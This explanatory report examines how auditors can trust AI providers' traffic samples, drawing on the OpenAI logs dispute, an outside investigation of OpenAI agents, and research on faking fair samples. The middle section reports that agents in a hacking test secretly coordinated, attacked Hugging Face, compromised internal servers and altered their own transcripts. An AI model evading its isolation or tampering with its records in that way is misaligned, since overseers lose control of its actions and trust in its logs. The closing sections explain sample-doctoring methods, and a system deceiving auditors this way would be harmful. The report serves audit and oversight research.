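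This kind of redaction interferes with the measurement. A byline is a person's name, so a filter that removes names also removes one of the best clues that a passage came from a newspaper. If the redaction also removes web addresses, publishers who search for their own will get a count that is too low.

In its summary *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the news aggregator Particle also reports that, according to court filings, OpenAI hashed the conversation identifiers, replacing each with a different code. Hashing is a normal privacy measure, but the publishers could not have matched the identifiers they received to those they had requested unless OpenAI also gave them the hash function and any secret value used with it.

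| Alleged defect | Stage | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of deleted or unsaved chats destroyed, and nearly all API logs | Retained | OpenAI's written answers and lawyers' letters |
| Tens of billions of chats made unsearchable | Retained | Court filings about preservation |
| Over a million selected chats deleted before delivery | Retained, after the draw | OpenAI's production of the sample, then testimony |
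| 731,402 selected chats replaced | Drawn | Email from OpenAI's lawyers, then testimony |
| Too few chats with web search | Drawn | The publishers' expert analysis |
| Outlet names and other text removed | Redacted and handed over | The publishers' attempts to search the delivered logs |

### The 88 million conversations OpenAI already had

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding better evidence. By June 2023, OpenAI staff had compiled a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations for Giraffe, an internal project that studied regurgitation. The company also had a set of 10 million conversations. Both sets had already been stripped of personal details. The publishers say they learned what the sets were only through Monaco's testimony, after OpenAI had told the court for nearly two years that it could not readily search its logs.

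Monaco swore in May 2025 that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that even a proof of concept would need dedicated engineering time. The publishers say that Giraffe proves this false. Whether it does depends on which logs he meant, since searching a prepared set of 78 million conversations is a far smaller job than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. OpenAI could have been right about the full archive and still misled the court by not mentioning the smaller sets, which would have been useful to anyone choosing between a search and a sample.

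An auditor could use the Giraffe sets to check the agreed sample, but not to replace it. The larger set was finished 17 months before the end of the study period, and neither includes web-search conversations. If regurgitation was much more common in the 78 million Giraffe conversations than in the agreed sample for the same months, one of the two sets must be unrepresentative. It wouldn't be obvious which, since OpenAI may have chosen conversations for Giraffe because they looked likely to contain copied text.

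### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI opposed the news publishers' motion for discovery sanctions in mid-August 2026. It denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, 2026). It accused the publishers of mischaracterising events and building a case on routine discovery practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026), and claimed they want an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The company says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation.

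OpenAI's position on deletion is stronger than the motion suggests, at least for the earlier period. Law360's *OpenAI* reports that at a conference on January 22, 2025, the court refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs. OpenAI's routine deletions between then and May 13 therefore did not breach an order to keep everything. The publishers reply that a company must suspend routine deletion of relevant evidence once someone sues it, even without a court order. But users had asked OpenAI to erase some of these conversations, and the company had an obligation to those users too. OpenAI (2025) opposed the May order within ten days and proposed what it called a privacy-conscious alternative.

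If the deletions after May 13 happened as the publishers describe, they are harder to excuse, because the order covered exactly the data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI says it did not violate the order, and outsiders can't check either account because parts of the motion are redacted.

OpenAI has also answered the complaint about the Giraffe sets, telling the court in early 2026 that they were incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same source as the 20 million. In May 2026 it said that the 78 million conversations had been open to inspection since April 2025, on a computer set up for reviewing training data. The publishers find this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's months of resistance to producing them. They argue that OpenAI either did not know what it had made available or knew and did not say so.

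OpenAI and the publishers agree on some facts about the replacements. OpenAI's own lawyers gave the number of conversations removed, 731,402, in an email on January 22, 2026. The two sides disagree about why those conversations had to be removed and what difference it made. Regurgitation is so rare that the missing conversations could easily change the result. Under the PCAOB's rule for missing items, an auditor in the publishers' position would therefore need other evidence about how OpenAI lost them.

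### What the judges have decided

Wang and Stein ruled that OpenAI had to produce the whole sample. On March 9, 2026, Wang also ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, the combined size of the two Giraffe sets. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions.

Law360's *In Re* (2025), a regularly updated page on the case, reports that in April 2026 the judge also criticised OpenAI's conduct when the publishers questioned Monaco under oath. She found that his lack of preparation and repeated objections by OpenAI's lawyers had impeded the deposition, and she gave the publishers more time with him. Her finding concerns one deposition and doesn't establish that OpenAI manipulated the sample.

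The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI violated the May 2025 order. Wang called it "an ongoing issue" at a hearing in February 2026. After the publishers filed their July motion, she asked both sides to propose a timetable for further briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. News coverage up to early November reported no ruling on the motion. Rijo wrote on November 2 that the parties were also still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle the main copyright questions without a trial. OpenAI's page on the lawsuit lists court orders in its favour up to October 2026 but no decision on sanctions, which the company would probably have listed if it had won.

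### Anthropic's sample of 5 million

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics. According to OpenAI, Anthropic offered to produce 5 million prompt-output pairs without filtering them for relevance. Wang cited the case when she ordered OpenAI to produce its full sample. OpenAI objected that the *Concord* judge, Susan van Keulen, had issued orders about the sample but never had to decide whether to allow a relevance filter, because Anthropic hadn't asked for one.

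OpenAI is right that one company's voluntary offer doesn't bind another. But the offer suggests that a provider can hand over a large unfiltered sample and still consider the privacy problem solvable. An unfiltered sample also lets the other side choose its own search terms and change them later, which it can't do if the provider hands over only the logs that match a search.

The two samples use different units. A prompt-output pair is one question and one answer, while each of OpenAI's records is a whole conversation. At ten pairs per conversation, 5 million pairs would amount to the content of only 500,000 conversations. A single pair generally reveals less about a user's life than a long exchange. But someone who wants the words of a song might ask for one verse at a time, and a sample of separate pairs would probably include only one verse, which a reviewer could mistake for a short quotation.

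If Anthropic drew the pairs at random and the music publishers found no copied lyrics in them, the publishers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6 answers per million contain copied lyrics. That would be strong evidence about single answers, but it would not rule out copying spread over several.

### Powers that a voluntary auditor lacks

The publishers first saw the name Giraffe in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. In February 2025 they wrote to OpenAI about datasets they had found through a project document and a source code directory. When they asked in June 2025 whether one of the datasets contained an analysis of regurgitation in real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's lawyer replied that this belief was "mistaken". The publishers got a fuller account in April 2026, when Monaco testified a second time. A hired auditor would probably never have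 seen the list of search terms, and would have had little choice but to accept the June 2025 answer.

The court could also make OpenAI answer written questions about how much it had deleted. It ordered an assessment of the lost data, for which OpenAI searched the tables where it keeps conversations for 30 days. It could override the company's refusal to produce the sample, and then demand a better version when the first was unusable. In a voluntary audit, the auditor can ask for all these things, but if the provider refuses, the auditor can only qualify the report or withdraw.

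Courts can also penalize a party for losing evidence. The publishers want Wang to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, while they remain free to use them as examples of how ChatGPT works. They also want the court to treat as established that the full logs would have shown substantial and systematic regurgitation, and to tell the jury so. This would remove much of the benefit of losing unfavourable records, but it would be a severe penalty because the jury would have to accept something that the surviving evidence may not show. US federal rules allow a court to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if it finds that the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them.

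Using these powers was slow and expensive. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences before the July filing. Few auditors could spend that much on one sample. Much of what the publishers learned is still secret, so other researchers can't use it to check ChatGPT.

The court also could not supply the deleted conversations, which OpenAI says cannot be restored. OpenAI also told the publishers it has no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs, so even a complete record may be hard to interpret. Before the sample was drawn, OpenAI could have published a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a set of records without revealing them. The publishers could then have detected any replaced conversation by checking it against the fingerprint, without relying on an email from OpenAI's lawyers.

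## What samples do AI auditors get today, and what do the rules require?

In the best-documented cases, auditors working with an AI company by agreement have received records of tests and training rather than samples of customer traffic. The fullest account comes from an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their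 findings and explains, in unusual detail, what data they received and what they lacked.

The investigators studied agent runs from an evaluation, not customer traffic, so the usual privacy objections to sharing logs didn't arise. An audit of real conversations would probably be harder. But like traffic auditors, the investigators started with records that the provider, in this case OpenAI, had picked out for them, and they had to work out how much was missing.

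### Who chose the dates and the questions

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software server that day. The investigators' terms did not cover that claim. OpenAI chose July 13 because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account of when it cut the agents off both supported that date.

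The end date was reasonable for studying the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's problems began before the period studied and continued after it. At a security conference, OpenAI said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and kept compromising its own systems after July 13. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from July 7 or later. Everything outside the period studied had an inclusion probability of zero.

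METR and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for similar incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate.

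### How 80 transcripts became 1,300

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. The data grew each time they questioned it.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Search for signs of steps in the intrusion | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | As before | Roughly 30% of activity |
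| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Added test runs from July 7–13 that mentioned the main message board | A bit over 90% of message board activity |

A transcript here is the record of one agent's run, including its written reasoning. OpenAI selected the first 285 transcripts by keyword, searching for mentions of Hugging Face, particular security flaws and other signs of the attack. This was a sensible way to find the most dramatic runs quickly, but it left the number of missed runs unknown.

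On August 3, the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose that option because assembling everything would take much longer.

The investigators could measure the gaps because OpenAI had also given them a copy of the main message board, with about 63,000 ordinary messages and about 6,000 files. On the second visit, they drew 100 ordinary messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the run for only three of those. They told OpenAI that the transcripts seemed to contain a minority of the relevant activity.

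Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate. With three matches, the 95% confidence interval for the share covered is 4% to 48%, which only just supports the word "minority". OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found six matches, which gives an interval of 16% to 68%. It later repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack. It matched 25% of those and, allowing for missed matches, estimated the transcripts' coverage at roughly 30%.

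OpenAI sent this result on August 12 and invited the investigators to return and study a more complete set. For the third visit, it ran a simple search that the investigators could understand and that resembled one they had proposed. The search collected every ExploitGym run from July 7 to 13 whose transcript contained both the message board's address and the letters agents used to mark their messages, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The combined total was about 1,300, so roughly a hundred of the original 285 were not among the 1,196.

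The investigators repeated their test on the larger set with 100 new messages. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that wrote the message. They linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not trace the last one at all. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it.

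At 95% confidence, one failure in 100 means the first share is above about 95%, and seven in 100 mean the second is above about 87%. The conclusions are therefore reasonable, although "well over 95%" relies a little on the best estimate of 99% rather than the lower limit.

The test samples messages rather than agents, so agents who wrote a lot dominate the sample. This matters more than the test's margin of error. Suppose OpenAI's search had missed 100 agents who each posted once. They would make up about 8% of the agents on the board but only 0.16% of its messages, and a random draw of 100 messages would include none of their messages 85% of the time. The test also can't detect an agent that read the board without posting.

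### What stayed missing

Many transcripts were incomplete because some ended early and others lost some of their history when the software restarted. The investigators first calculated that restarts had erased 7.5% of the time the agents ran after finding the board. They then lowered their estimate of lost activity to 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers can't check the correction. The lower figure does fit the results of the message test.

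Agents also communicated in places the copy of the message board did not cover. OpenAI estimated that the copy held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same server, and the investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to that server, so agents could have deleted messages before it was made. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

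Agents had also altered about 7% of the transcripts, which the investigators discovered only on their third visit.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for other facts. They could not search its systems, so they requested datasets, which OpenAI's staff extracted. They also could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, but a provider that carefully removed whole passages might leave no trace.

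The three investigators also could not read all the material themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They gave most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits. It wrote more than a thousand pages, made errors that took them some time to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation. The investigators did not catch it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

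### Redactions, critics and the investigators' reply

OpenAI agreed that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. It had the right to redact other non-public information, and it used that right to withhold various numbers and technical details as intellectual property. It allowed the investigators to publish thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version, and they had to paraphrase the rest.

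To address this, the investigators stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement. Readers still can't see the missing material, but someone who has seen it vouches that it would not change the result, which is very useful if readers trust the investigators.

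METR needs good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They admit that these incentives influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They accepted no payment beyond the computing credits.

Critics said that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Some objected to using a model to investigate an incident in which it had taken part. Others denied that the report was independent at all, because OpenAI could delete text and could decline to invite anyone next time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called it "not exactly a complete study", citing the reliance on AI agents. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

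Wijk and colleagues had already conceded much of this in their report. They reply that nobody could have investigated so much data in the time available without AI help, and that OpenAI's staff answered questions openly and supplied more data when asked. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

I think the critics are right that OpenAI held the power. It could have refused the third visit, and the public would then have had a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity. But OpenAI also chose to confirm that embarrassing figure with its own larger test and let the investigators publish it, which suggests it wanted more than favourable publicity.

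### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers could tell how much an audit proves.

AAL-1 is the highest level auditors had reached at the time of writing, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At the low end of the scale, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. An auditor could accept a provider's sample at AAL-1 as long as the report said who chose it.

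AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. For a traffic sample, I take this to mean that the auditor sees how the provider built the sampling frame and checks some of its counts against other records.

Auditors assume even less at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. A traffic auditor at AAL-4 would have to show that the provider had not hidden bad conversations before the sample was drawn.

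By these criteria, the OpenAI investigation began near AAL-1 and moved closer to AAL-2 only in the completeness of the transcripts. It stayed far from AAL-2 in breadth because the agreed questions excluded most of the company's practices. It also could not rule out deception, since the transcripts and the message board used to check them both came from OpenAI.

### What became of the embedded-evaluator pledges

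In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed a White House document that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The promise is voluntary, and evaluators have no uniform rules to work under.

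Both companies have since signed up evaluators. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and has run a joint business group with the firm since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

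Anthropic also agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic can't forbid publication and may ask for redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's terms in August, which let it remove anything non-public. But Anthropic's staff may not share user data, legal material or information about the models' architecture. Without user data, METR couldn't read a sample of real conversations to find out, for example, how often Claude gives users dangerous medical advice.

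On November 16, OpenAI announced four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
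| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives scores. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.)

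None of the four firms is responsible for measuring how ChatGPT treats its customers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its researchers use, including model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. Some of the training data may come from real conversations, but providers select and filter data for training, so it can't replace a random sample of traffic.

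Few outside observers think OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's. The blogger also noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

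Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

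Access to staff would matter for a traffic audit too. An engineer can tell an auditor things the auditor would not otherwise know to ask about, such as that a team changed a classifier's threshold in March or that one product writes to a separate log. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how OpenAI had built their datasets.

Employees may now be more reluctant to have such conversations. In early October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak to third parties.

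Apollo Research secured some protection for its readers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned in conversation and can't publish without confirmation, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency". An auditor who receives a traffic sample should want the same right, so that a report can at least disclose which products, dates and counts the provider withheld.

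### What the professional standards and laws require

Financial auditors have much stricter rules about evidence from the company they are auditing. Under AS 2315, the US sampling standard, the auditor chooses the sample, and every item in the population should have a chance of being selected. Under AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, the auditor must test whether information produced by the company is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor must also consider whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

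Wijk and colleagues had to do almost exactly what AS 1105 describes, but no rule supported them. If AS 1105 applied to a traffic audit, the auditor could not rely only on a provider's statement that its sampling frame contains every conversation from March. The auditor might compare the frame with billing totals or test the software that writes the logs. But these standards govern audits of financial statements, and an AI company that publishes audited accounts has no duty under them to let anyone audit its chat logs.

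The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how to perform these audits. It requires the auditor, rather than the company, to choose the size of any sample and the sampling method, and the sample must be representative. These rules cover an AI provider only for services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines.

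The EU's AI Act applies directly to the makers of general-purpose AI models, but it gives investigative powers to the European Commission rather than to private auditors. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Access to a model doesn't include access to its traffic, so to get a traffic sample the Commission would probably have to request it as additional information under Article 91 and explain why the sample is necessary.

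In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest towards making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, the law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This requirement doesn't by itself give auditors a fair sample of user conversations, because they can check many compliance questions from policies, interviews and test results without reading any conversations.

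Two California bills introduced in 2025 address who should audit AI. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Either bill could exclude auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but even a qualified auditor needs to know whether the provider's list of conversations is complete.

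## Can an auditor tell from the sample alone that it is biased?

An auditor can check a supplied sample by comparing it with what they already know about the traffic. If a fifth of a chatbot's conversations are in Spanish but only a tenth of the sample is, the sample underrepresents Spanish conversations. The auditor can use a *goodness-of-fit test* to check whether a sample could plausibly have come from a known distribution, or a *two-sample test* to check whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. Both tests are easy to run and will catch careless mistakes, such as taking every record from one server. They are much less likely to detect bias when a provider chooses records with the tests in mind.

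### How to fake a fair sample

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara studied this problem for automated decisions such as loans in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019). In their scenario, a company makes unfair decisions and publishes a subset of its records, including the decisions, as evidence that it is fair. Anyone can then calculate a fairness measure from the subset. The researchers used the gap between two groups' approval rates.

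A crude way for the company to fake a small gap in approval rates is to sort its records into approved men, rejected men, approved women and rejected women, then choose how many to draw from each group so that the rates come out equal. But if the company favours men, it has to leave out many approved men, who tend to have high incomes. The men in the sample then look poorer than the real male applicants, and an auditor who knows the real incomes may notice.

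*Stealthily biased sampling* meets the same quotas while keeping the sample as close as possible to the true distribution. Fukuchi and colleagues measured closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*. If the two distributions were heaps of sand, this would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far. Replacing an applicant with someone with nearly the same income adds little to the distance, so the algorithm looks for applicants who resemble each other but received different decisions.

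To study detection, they imagined a game in which an auditor receives either a fair sample or a doctored one, with equal probability, and guesses which it is. The auditor's *advantage* is the difference between their chance of guessing correctly and one half. They proved a limit for an auditor who knows the true distribution and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

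advantage ≤ (K/C)^(1/s) × W + 4K! × ((1 + T)/K)^K

K is the number of records in the sample, W is the Wasserstein distance between fair and doctored samples, and T is the share of records that the company shifts between quotas. C and s describe how tightly the true records cluster. The second term shrinks rapidly as K grows, so the company also minimises the upper limit on the auditor's advantage when it minimises W.

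The theorem covers only one test, so Fukuchi and colleagues went too far in concluding that any realistic auditor, who knows less, would do even worse. The theorem's limit on an auditor's advantage is also useful only when it is small, because that advantage can never exceed one half.

The main experiment used an invented lender that approved applicants with incomes above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or above 0.3 if they belonged to a favoured group. It therefore approved 70% of the favoured group and 50% of the others. The lender published 200 of its 1,000 records. The auditor knew the incomes and groups of 200 independent applicants, but not the lender's decisions on them. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare their incomes with those in the published sample, both overall and within each group.

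Across 100 repetitions, both methods cut the apparent gap from 0.2 to below 0.1. When the lender aimed for 60% approval in both groups, the tests rejected the stealthy samples about 5% of the time, which is how often they would reject honest samples. They rejected the crude samples more often.

The two experiments with real data provide weaker evidence. One used the COMPAS dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida, and the other used the Adult dataset of US census records. Fukuchi and colleagues give no detection rates for either, because they found tests on many features at once too weak to use. They compared Wasserstein distances instead. On the COMPAS data, the best stealthy samples were no further from an independent reference set than honest samples were.

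A lender that decided partly at random could make both groups' approval rates look like anything from 25% to 95% without detection, whereas before it could safely show only 60%. If two identical applicants can get different decisions, the lender can drop one from the sample and keep the other without changing any feature the auditor can compare. AI providers are in a similar position, because a model may answer the same question well one day and badly the next.

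### What later studies found

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) considers a checker with far more information, a supervisory authority that holds the company's full dataset, including every decision, and runs seven tests on the sample. The authority could also calculate the true fairness measure directly from the full dataset, but it uses the tests to decide whether the company cheated. The fairness measure is the lower of two groups' rates of favourable outcomes divided by the higher, and regulators often expect it to be at least 0.8.

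The table gives the fairest-looking ratio that any of their methods achieved while passing all seven tests. Samples contained 10% or 20% of the records, which is 500 or 1,000 for Adult and 2,000 or 4,000 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
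| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In four of the seven datasets, the company couldn't get close to 0.8 without being detected. In the bank fraud dataset, only about 1% of records had the outcome in question, so the company needed to change few of them to make a very unfair system look perfectly fair. This result is the most worrying for AI traffic because serious chatbot failures are also rare.

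Lafargue and colleagues also retested the 2019 method on the Adult data, and only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfavourable to the older method, which is designed to produce perfect fairness and doesn't allow a smaller, safer improvement. Even so, the original auditor seems to have failed partly because it had so little information. But a dishonest company needs only one sample that passes, and if it knows the tests, it can run them itself before delivering a sample.

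A large dataset no longer gives much protection. The original algorithm became impractical above about 10,000 records, but *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Yamamoto and Hara, 2025) presents a version that is about ten times faster on large datasets. The method can also work on images as well as tables of numbers, though Lafargue and colleagues did not test it on text. With photographs of faces, they raised a ratio of about 0.35 to at least 0.95 in most of their 10% samples without detection, but never above 0.7 in the 20% samples.

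### A worked example with chat traffic

Suppose a provider served 10 million conversations in March, and 2% of them contained a harmful answer. The auditor asks for a sample of 10,000. The provider draws a fair sample, which contains about 200 harmful conversations, and uses its own classifier to look for them. It then swaps 100 of the harmful conversations for harmless ones in the same language, of about the same length and from the same hour. The rate of harmful conversations in the sample is now about 1%.

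To get a sample with 100 or fewer harmful conversations, the provider has to select conversations based on whether they are harmful. The probability that a fair draw contains so few is less than one in a trillion, so the provider could not have produced the sample by repeatedly redrawing.

The auditor sorts the sample into five languages, four length bands and six blocks of the day, which makes 120 cells. They compare the number of records in each cell, O, with the number expected from the whole month's traffic, E, using the standard chi-squared statistic:

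χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

For a fair draw, χ² averages 119 and exceeds about 145 only 5% of the time, so the auditor rejects any sample above 145. The provider took each replacement from the same cell as the conversation it replaced, so the cell counts and χ² are the same as in the original fair draw. The auditor therefore rejects this provider's samples 5% of the time, as often as an honest provider's, and a larger sample would not raise that rate.

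An auditor could catch a provider whose sample matches the expected counts too closely. If the provider filled every cell with exactly the expected number, χ² would be close to zero, but a fair draw gives a χ² below 80 only about once in 400 draws.

The provider hardly needs to match the replacements to the conversations it removes, because harmful conversations are such a small part of the traffic that removing half of them barely changes anything else about the sample. Suppose 40% of harmful conversations happen at night, compared with 25% of harmless ones, and the provider ignores the time of day when it chooses harmless replacements. The share of night conversations in the sample falls from 25.3% to 25.15%. In a sample of 10,000, chance moves that share by about 0.43 percentage points, so a test at the 5% level rejects the doctored sample only about 6% of the time. The auditor would need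 about 660,000 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

An auditor who reads and grades all 10,000 conversations will find a harm rate of 1%, and nothing else in the sample contradicts that figure.

### What the auditor needs from outside the sample

To catch this provider, the auditor needs evidence about harm, or about something closely tied to it, that the provider can't adjust.

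The most direct evidence comes from an *independent reference sample*. Users could donate their conversations, or a business customer could share its own logs, and the auditor would grade them the same way as the provider's sample. Suppose the auditor collects 2,000 such conversations and their true harm rate is also 2%. About 40 will be harmful, and a two-sample test against the provider's 1% would detect the difference more than 90% of the time.

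The auditor also needs some assurance that the donors' conversations resemble the rest of the traffic. If people donate mainly after a bad experience, an honest provider will look dishonest. Public collections are probably too rough for this purpose, since OpenAI's estimates from WildChat were off by more, on average, than the factor of two that this provider is hiding. It would be fairer to ask the provider for an extra sample limited to users like the donors, in the same countries and on the same plans. (The auditor can also look for the donated conversations in the provider's records, but that is a check for missing records.)

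The provider must not know what is in the reference sample. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies platforms that change their answers when an auditor queries them. It proves that if a platform knows which sets of answers the auditor would accept as honest, it can always choose one that also looks fair. A similar problem arises with supplied samples. If the provider learns that all the donors are English speakers on the free plan, it can leave conversations from that group alone and remove harmful ones from other users.

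A few secret checks are not enough if the provider has to falsify very little. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an auditor who independently knows the correct result for k of the n items in an audit. If the provider falsifies m items, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check. In one of their examples, the provider can hide a small disparity by changing two answers out of 400. With q = 0.8, five checks would catch it only 2% of the time.

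Godinot and colleagues propose requiring the provider to prepare a larger set of answers without learning which ones the auditor will read. With a set of 2,000, the provider can pass 95% of the time by changing about 220 answers, but the same five checks would detect those changes 37% of the time. The 37% figure may overstate the benefit, because their theorem gives a number of changes sufficient to pass, and a clever provider might need fewer.

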